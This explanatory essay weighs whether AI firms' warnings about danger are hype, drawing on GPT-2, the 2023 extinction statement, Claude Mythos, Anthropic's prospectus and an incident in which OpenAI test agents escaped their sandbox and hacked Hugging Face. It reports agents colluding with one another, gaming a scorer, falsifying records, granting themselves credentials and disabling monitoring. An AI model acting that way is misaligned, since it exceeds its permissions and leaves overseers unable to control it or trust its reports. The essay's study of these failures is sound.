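A firm would find it hard to pursue all of these aims together. Shutting out rivals requires lawmakers to take the danger seriously enough to act, but a firm that only wanted to impress investors would prefer them to do nothing. Distraction is also risky for a company that gets more scrutiny each time it warns of danger.

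### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage a user typed in. It published only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was the right one. Many headlines reduced this to an AI "too dangerous to release", which is a good example of criti-hype in Vinsel's original sense.

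OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". By then the delay offered little protection, because two graduate students from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built and published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was wrong, at least in the model's first year, but people later used more capable models for all the harmful purposes OpenAI had listed. A fair criticism is that OpenAI raised the alarm one or two models too early. Still, a reader who remembered only the false alarm would have been badly prepared for the later misuse.

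In February 2019, OpenAI was still a non-profit and had nothing to sell, but it created a profit-making arm the following month and received $1 billion from Microsoft in July. The publicity may well have helped with both. A wish to distract people from ordinary harms is a poor explanation for the warning, because it was about fake news and spam, which people already worried about. OpenAI suggested that governments monitor the effects of AI more systematically, and did not ask for rules that would have stopped competitors from building similar models.

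### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

Many signatories did not work for AI firms. Among the field's best-known researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were university professors, and Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, the astronomer Martin Rees and the US congressman Ted Lieu also signed. None of them stood to make much money from the sale of chatbots, so a sales motive cannot explain the statement as a whole, though it might explain why some executives signed.

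The executives could sign without changing any of their firms' plans, because the sentence proposed no policy. The organisers had kept it short so that people who disagreed about remedies could agree on the problem, but this also makes a signature weak evidence of what the signer believed. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, then wrote that week that he did not think AI posed a risk of extinction, though he did think it was a serious danger of a more ordinary kind.

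The one-sentence statement proposed no policy, so it could not shut out rivals by itself. But Altman had asked the Senate two weeks earlier to require licences for the most powerful systems, and senators might have read the statement as support for his plan. Critics complained at the time that the statement distracted from harms AI was already causing. This charge fits the text better, since the text mentions none of those harms. However, a statement about extinction would naturally leave out copyright and bias, whatever the motives behind it.

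### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the general public, because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix their products before attackers had similar tools. It also offered up to $100 million of free use.

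At first outsiders had to take most of this on trust, because publishing the details of unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers. The UK government's AI Security Institute soon ran its own tests on Mythos, which succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three out of ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected one.

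Software makers had mixed experiences with Mythos. Mozilla repaired 271 vulnerabilities that it had found in the Firefox browser. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received a report that listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but his team judged that only one was real, and that it was minor. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", although he thought that AI tools were much better than older tools at finding flaws.

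The security company AISLE showed small, cheap models the relevant pieces of code for some of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and many of the models recognised the flaws too. But spotting a flaw in the right piece of code is far easier than searching an entire operating system for it, and AISLE had a commercial interest in the result because it sells its own AI security service.

The criti-hype claim that danger implies power holds better for Mythos than for any other warning, because the same skill that finds software flaws for attackers also finds them for the software's owner. The announcement was therefore excellent advertising to security departments. It was also largely true, as the institute and Mozilla found. Curl's experience shows only that the model did not do equally well everywhere.

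Anthropic gave up some sales by limiting access to Mythos, which is a reason to think it believed its warning. But it may have given up less than it appeared to, because Mythos was expensive to run and Anthropic planned to charge participants several times the price of its best public model once they had used up their free allowance. Within weeks, the institute found that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was already selling to the public, could also complete the simulated attack.

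### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also believed that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

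Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Seymour describes Hubinger's statement as officially sanctioned, while Stanciuc calls it unprompted. Neither offers evidence about whether Anthropic approved it.

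Coxon denied in the message that it was "a marketing stunt", but the denial proves nothing by itself. Jones objects that Coxon gave little detail about how extinction would happen and no evidence that it would. That is a reason not to be persuaded by the post, but it does not make the post an advertisement. Publicly calling your former employer irresponsible, or saying that your present employer lacks a plan, is a strange way to promote the company. The timing still aroused suspicion, because both companies were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic's sale was due on 19 November, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, a little over ten weeks after Coxon resigned.

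Amodei (2026) followed within days with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that companies should slow down the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, with the same faults but greater abilities, might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

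He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult.
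- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's past warnings had led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a careful version of the second accusation. He believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and already did the testing it would have the government require. He adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

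Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the officials who sometimes work inside banks. Those officials, however, are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who worked at Anthropic for a much lower salary than their colleagues might soon apply for a job there. If Anthropic's funders paid the evaluators as well as its engineers, the evaluators would hardly be independent. Karpf compares this to the case of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose the fraud at the energy company Enron, a lucrative client.

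A general slowdown also tends to preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But Altman and Elon Musk, two of his main rivals, both responded favourably, which is hard to explain if the plan was designed to defeat them. The companies most likely to suffer are small ones that cannot afford the testing, and developers who give their models away. That harm fits Petti's complaint about a concentrated industry better than it fits a plot by Anthropic alone.

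The idea that such warnings are a distraction explains little of the essay. Amodei listed cyberattacks and serious economic disruption alongside loss of control, and those two risks concern many people who have no interest in superintelligence. He did not, however, discuss the environmental harm that Marx considers more important.

The people who call safety warnings a plot can have interests too. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups promoted this story online because they wanted AI to remain unregulated. He accepts that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI and deserve scepticism. Dismissing a warning merely because a financial interest lies behind it would mean dismissing much of the backlash for the same reason.

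### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander, a blogger who has long taken AI risk seriously, thinks all three stories about corporate motives are clearly false, and he gives three arguments against them.

#### Experts without a stake are also worried

Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Hinton and Bengio began campaigning about AI's dangers in 2023. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, is not worried about those dangers, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

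Others risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions.

This is strong evidence against the idea that firms invented the danger to sell AI, and LeCun's case suggests that owning an AI company does not by itself make people issue warnings. The survey also weakens the claim that the warnings are meant as a distraction, since academics have no data centres of their own to draw attention away from. It may overstate the concern if worried researchers were more willing to answer. It is also almost no evidence against the idea that firms issue warnings to influence the rules, because a firm can share the experts' honest fears and still propose the remedy that suits it best.

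Vinsel's original complaint also still applies, because researchers inside and outside the companies could all be relying on the same exaggerated picture of what AI will be able to do. Counting worried experts cannot settle whether they are, but testing actual systems can help, as it did with Mythos.

#### The leaders were worried before they had companies

In October 2013, when he was not working in technology, Amodei discussed the risks of superintelligence with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, and the record runs to 62 pages. He started working in AI in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In 2017, while employed at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he hoped competing organisations could be made to cooperate on safety.

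That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to executives that the company might avert an arms race by forming a coalition of AI developers. According to a New Yorker account that Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not see how this would help the company win and kept asking how it could raise more money. If warnings were a well-known way to attract capital, one might expect Brockman to have liked the idea.

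This history makes it very unlikely that Amodei adopted his views to raise the price of Anthropic's shares. It is weaker evidence about how the company uses those views now. People who expect AI to be enormously powerful are more likely to found AI companies, and investors are more likely to back them, so sincere believers may end up in charge without anyone planning it. Fear of AI was also part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015, and it helped attract donors and researchers, so the belief and the sales pitch are hard to separate even at the start.

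The same history is no defence against the charge of shutting out rivals. Amodei has wanted AI developers to coordinate since at least 2017, long before he ran an AI company, so he probably did not devise the idea to protect Anthropic. But Anthropic was already ahead when he proposed his 2026 version, and Karpf's objections to that version apply regardless of when Amodei first had the idea.

#### The plot would be a foolish one

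Alexander calls the alleged plots "incredibly dumb". There is a good case for this view where customers are concerned, because AI companies evidently don't think that talk of extinction works in advertising. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials show AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter.

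Warnings can also provoke responses that would hurt the firms, including strict regulation or even a ban. They would be a poor distraction, because telling journalists that a product may kill people seems almost certain to attract more press attention.

Investors and recruits may respond differently from customers. Someone choosing between two jobs may be drawn to the company that claims to be handling the world's most important problem. Seeking favourable rules would also make sense if a firm could expect moderate ones. OpenAI called for licences in Washington after lobbying in Brussels to lighten the AI Act, so it evidently hoped to influence which rules it got. Whether this was regulatory capture depends on how lawmakers responded.

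### Anthropic's share prospectus

A prospectus is a useful test of whether warnings of danger are a sales pitch, because its readers are deciding whether to buy shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, devotes 69,800 of its roughly 240,000 words to risks, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within Anthropic share the concern.

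The length of Anthropic's risk disclosures means little. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, pointed out that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks.

Investors can sue over a false or misleading prospectus, so executives cannot exaggerate in it as freely as they can on stage. This gives some reason to take its content seriously. When Anthropic tells investors that some of its own people fear a catastrophe, it is probably telling the truth.

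But the law also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of. An investor who loses money may sue over a risk the company left out, and a clear warning makes such a suit much harder to win. Companies are rarely sued for listing a disaster that never happens. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have wanted the warning whether its executives thought extinction fairly likely or extremely remote, so the warning is weak evidence of which they believed.

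The more specific admissions are better evidence. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which might make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. Anthropic also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic accident. A company that only wanted legal protection could have used vaguer language, and these statements are unlikely to attract cautious investors such as pension funds.

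In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely and worries about its risks, concluded that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot", apparently to sound like a normal company. This is some evidence against the idea that danger is Anthropic's sales pitch, since a prospectus would be a natural place to emphasise it. Nolan thought the disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Both can be right, because Nolan was comparing Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz was comparing it with its own usual statements.

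In September Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic makes it the core of the business plan in its prospectus and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also made clear that, apart from the embedded evaluators, it would not slow down alone. The two positions are compatible if Amodei wants everyone to slow down and expects to race until they do. Still, the public heard more about the danger and investors heard more about the ambition, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were a sales pitch.

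Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School who helped compile a register of 103 AI risks, criticises the prospectus for counting harms only where they might cost Anthropic money. He found that it mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of their skills. This resembles the distraction Lennard complains of, but a prospectus exists to tell investors what they might lose, which is a simpler explanation. The prospectus also lists the risk that Anthropic's own public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation".

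## Promises about safeguards, and what happened when they were tested

Firms that warn about the power of their own technology usually add that they have it under control. IBM reassured people in the 1950s by telling them that computers were unintelligent, whereas a firm that vouches for its safeguards admits that its system could do harm and asks people to trust the safeguards to prevent it. This suits a firm with several audiences, because investors hear that the product is powerful and regulators hear that someone responsible is in charge of it.

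Promises about safeguards are harder for outsiders to check than claims that a system's abilities are modest. Anyone who can use a product can test what it does, as the American Civil Liberties Union did with Amazon's face-matching software, and can test its safeguards, for example by trying to make a chatbot help with a crime. But some of the most important safeguards are meant to contain models that a company has not released, and normally only the company's own staff see whether they work.

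A safeguard protects people only if it covers every place the danger arises, works against the system it is meant to restrain, and has somebody responding to its alarms. A firm can truthfully say that it monitors its models even if it monitors only some of them or nobody responds to the alarms. A clean test record is also weak evidence that a safeguard works. If a control fails on average once in 1,000 runs, a company has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 test runs, but should expect about 1,000 failures in a million further runs.

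### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team, which aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. AI researchers compete hard for computing power, so OpenAI seemed unlikely to make this promise unless it took the problem seriously.

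The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune soon reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it close to 20% and had repeatedly refused its requests for more. Leike's public statement supports their claim of a shortage, but he didn't say how large it was.

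The wording of the pledge would have made it hard to enforce. The phrase "secured to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, while OpenAI's supply of computing power kept growing. If that supply grew tenfold, the promised fifth would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also gave itself four years, so it could have provided little at first and still kept its word later.

In August 2024, after US senators had asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Sam Altman wrote that it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work "across the entire company". The original announcement partly supported this reading, since it had said that many teams would contribute. But safety work across a company includes things it must do anyway to sell its products, such as stopping a chatbot from abusing customers. To show that it had kept the promise, OpenAI would have to publish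 how much computing power it used and what it counted as safety work.

### Test results that did not support the conclusion

The leading developers test new models for dangerous abilities and publish reports on the results. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and mainly criticized the companies for publishing scores without explaining why those scores meant a model was safe.

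In its report on the model o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, but had not reached that point. Reaching it would have put o3 in OpenAI's high-risk category. On one of the report's four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning that strong models would soon all score too high for the test to tell them apart. On the other three, OpenAI's models matched or substantially outperformed human experts.

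These scores do not prove that o3 could help a beginner make a weapon, since answering an expert's questions is different from guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work. But they do not rule it out, and OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its conclusion. It could have supported that conclusion by showing, for instance, that beginners with o3 did no better at a realistic laboratory task than beginners with a search engine.

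Low scores can also mislead if testers don't bring out a model's full abilities. Meta reported poor results on some hacking tests, but other researchers repeated one set with better methods and raised the score from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman agreed with Meta that its model wasn't dangerous, but thought Meta had concluded this for a bad reason.

The number of attempts also makes a large difference. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and an attacker can usually try again. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, with one attempt allowed. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it rose to about 0.72.

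One reader replied that the companies' high thresholds for danger were defensible because the tests of the time didn't require models to remember much or learn as they went along, and so made them look more useful than they were. The argument is reasonable, but the companies had not made it in their reports. Stein-Perlman was also unsure how much difference better reports would make, and did not expect test results to affect companies' decisions much.

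In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and in July OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent. In August Stein-Perlman wrote that companies had started to rely on safeguards to argue that their models were safe. This argument was more candid than calling a model harmless on thin evidence, but it also meant that the public's safety depended more on controls that outsiders could only partly inspect.

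### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's published safety framework, as revised in April 2025, dealt mainly with models it was about to release. Models with "high" capability needed safeguards against severe harm before release, and only those at the more dangerous "critical" level also needed them during development. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its future models might be very good at hacking and said it relied on access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing network traffic, and monitoring.

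In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from their isolated environment during a test of hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

In August, OpenAI published its own explanation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which says the attack "should never have occurred" and calls it a "warning shot". Several states were already looking into the matter. That month a coalition of attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law" (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

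In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The table compares the state's allegations about each safeguard with OpenAI's account from August.

| Safeguard | What California alleges | What OpenAI acknowledges |
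|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | It was "flawed and exploitable" | OpenAI had tested it, but the agents got out through flaws that were unknown at the time |
| Protections used on public models | OpenAI deliberately left them out of its experiments | They were not in place for these tests |
| Monitoring | The tests lacked proper oversight | Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, were not running on these tests |
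| Response to warnings | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Some early signs should have led to an earlier response |

The two sides agree on much of what went wrong but disagree about whether OpenAI should have foreseen it. A court will also have to decide whether OpenAI's earlier statements misled people.

OpenAI's safeguards may have been quite good where it used them. In a test OpenAI built after the attack, the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into computer infrastructure. OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That result may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve how they detect this kind of behaviour.

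If OpenAI is right about the monitors, the main failure was in what they covered. Before the attack, the company was monitoring many of its largest training runs and a "significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents. So it could truthfully have said that it invested heavily in monitoring, and most listeners would have assumed that the monitoring covered a test in which it asked its models to hack with their usual protections removed.

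The warnings also reached people who did not act on them. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents were getting internet access they should not have had. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the security team dealt with an outage the agents had caused, and testing resumed. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating with each other.

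OpenAI described this lapse in two ways on the same day. In its technical report, as quoted by Axios, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in its blog post it wrote that they "should have". The second wording is closer to an admission of fault, which is roughly what California has to prove.

Earlier, in a July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) had told readers that no models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face. This reassurance was accurate, but it did not cover the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems. Axios reports that in a separate test on 19 July, a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major release, gave itself an administrator's credential inside the company. A reader of the July update could easily have concluded that the problem was confined to a research model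 that nobody would use.

### The claim of 80 losses of control

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number comes from the state's account of what OpenAI disclosed. In a public statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

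How alarming this is depends on what counts as a loss of control and how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty agents each opening a forbidden website would matter much less than eighty attacks on other companies. Bonta alleges that some of the other incidents were serious, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases that held health information. He also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and of answering subpoenas with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

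The accounts conflict over how OpenAI discovered the attack. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI wrote in August that its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that its staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day and then notified Hugging Face. Either way, Hugging Face found the intruders first, since it had announced the breach on 16 July.

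OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing, so his reply is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI is unusually careless. It does not address whether OpenAI misled people about its controls. In the statement that Boone quotes, Pusateri neither disputed nor explained the figure of 80.

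California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. It is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. A thousand violations would cost each defendant $2.5 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, so an order to change how it tests models could matter far more.

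### What outside investigators found

OpenAI let two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at the company. They drew on more than a thousand records of what individual agents had done and thought. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

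The agents' training evidently had some effect during the attack, but far too little for a developer to rely on if other controls failed. Wijk and colleagues tracked 533 agents that were active around the height of the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help the group. OpenAI found that some agents refused, and that a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

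The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records to show different actions from the ones they had taken. The examples were crude tests, meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. Still, a company that monitors its agents by reading such records needs to be sure the agents cannot alter them.

These findings are good evidence about what the agents did, but not about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The agreement with OpenAI excluded that question and the company's planned repairs, as Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary of the investigation. In a statement to CNBC, which Smalley quotes, Pusateri said OpenAI had "commissioned and published a separate independent report", but the investigators took no payment and published the report themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators edited the emphasis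 and tone in response to the company's comments. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

METR has since said that a full inquiry would need to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training had caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. According to The Decoder, this could take weeks or months. Few companies would welcome outsiders for that long, but without such an inquiry the public has to rely on the company's own account of its fixes.

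OpenAI promised new safeguards in August. It now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses software tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. It lost time and money by doing so, which is better evidence of concern than a blog post.

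By early October, according to Boone's summary of the complaint, OpenAI was reporting that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing both, but the disclosures suggest that its August promises would not be enough for long, even if it kept them.

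### Doubts among employees

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

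OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point, because a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

The report does not give the share of employees who hold these views, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to journalists. But these employees see what happens in tests, so their doubts are more informative than an outsider's. Their doubts are also consistent with the companies' public statements. Anthropic had already admitted in its prospectus that some of its people feared a catastrophe. It would be more serious if a firm told customers that it could contain a model while its own staff were recording that it could not.

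### When contradictions become a legal risk

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is now looking for contradictions of this kind. In October 2026 it confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation it began that summer. CBS News reported, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and might force the company to change how it designs its models.

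The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law, but it is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, as it did earlier against firms that exaggerated what their AI could do. Its "reasonable basis" rule also applies to claims about safeguards, and a promise to contain a model that can hack should require a great deal of evidence.

New state laws will give investigators more to compare. Besides safety frameworks and risk summaries, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Connecticut has passed a law requiring large developers to collect anonymous reports from staff about catastrophic risks and summarise them every quarter for the company's officers and directors. Pao and colleagues point out that if a catastrophe later made the share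 price fall sharply, investors could use those summaries to argue that the company had known its public statements were false.

The investors' case against Cruise suggests how this could work. After a 2023 accident, the driverless-car company publicly suggested that its car had stopped on impact, without mentioning that it had dragged a pedestrian. Federal and state rules required Cruise to report what had happened. The court compared the regulatory record with Cruise's public statements and found the differences large enough to let investors proceed with their claims that the statements were false and that Cruise had the state of mind that fraud requires.

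Suppose Harrow, the invented insurance software firm, could earn an extra $5 million by telling customers that a trained person reviews every claim, when its staff review only half. If Harrow had to pay $50 million when someone proved this false, the lie would be profitable as long as the chance of proof was below 10%. A law requiring Harrow to report how many claims its staff reviewed wouldn't change either sum, but it could easily raise that chance above 10%.

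Harrow could also protect itself by being vague, for example by saying only that it takes human oversight seriously, which nobody could disprove. Pao and colleagues advise companies to avoid technical terms in public statements where they can, because courts hold speakers to the definitions of those terms, and to be careful with words such as "all" and "every". They also recommend writing down the factual basis for each claim before making it, which would do more for the public. If companies follow only the advice about wording, their public assurances will become less informative even as their filings become more precise.

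Disclosure laws can also miss serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, because it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that the reports go to a state emergency office, not the public. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed failures to contain their models, and outsiders could not tell whether the others had avoided such failures or kept quiet about them.

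Voluntary disclosure can also put a company at a disadvantage. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports about agents disabling its monitoring and about how difficult it is to supervise stronger models. A rival that had found the same problems and published nothing would have given the state less to use against it. Requiring every developer to report problems, including accidents during testing, would remove much of the advantage of staying silent.

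## How much a warning from an interested source should count

An AI company may profit from exaggerating the dangers of its technology or from hiding them. How much people should believe its warning about a danger depends on how likely they thought the danger was beforehand, and on how much more readily the company would warn of a real danger than of an imaginary one.

### The updating rule

Suppose a company could warn of some danger in 1,000 situations, and the danger is real in 100 of them, or 10%. A candid company warns when its evidence points to danger, but that evidence is imperfect, so it warns in 80% of the dangerous situations and 10% of the safe ones. That makes 80 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so someone who hears a warning should put the chance of danger at 80 in 170, or about 47%.

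A promotional company warns partly because alarm is good for business. It warns in 90% of the 100 dangerous situations and 60% of the 900 safe ones, which makes 90 correct warnings and 540 false ones. Its warning should raise a listener's estimate of the danger only from 10% to about 14%, even if it uses the same words as the candid company.

The general formula, Bayes' rule, is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Let D mean that the danger is real and W that the company warns of it. The probability that the danger is real and the company warns is P(D) × P(W | D), where P(W | D) is the chance of a warning if the danger is real. The probability that there is no danger and the company warns anyway is P(not D) × P(W | not D). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds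 of danger after a warning:

P(D | W) / P(not D | W) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(W | D) / P(W | not D)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is 8 for the candid company (0.8 ÷ 0.1) and 1.5 for the promotional one (0.9 ÷ 0.6). Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by these ratios gives odds of 8 to 9 and 1 to 6, which are the same 47% and 14% as before.

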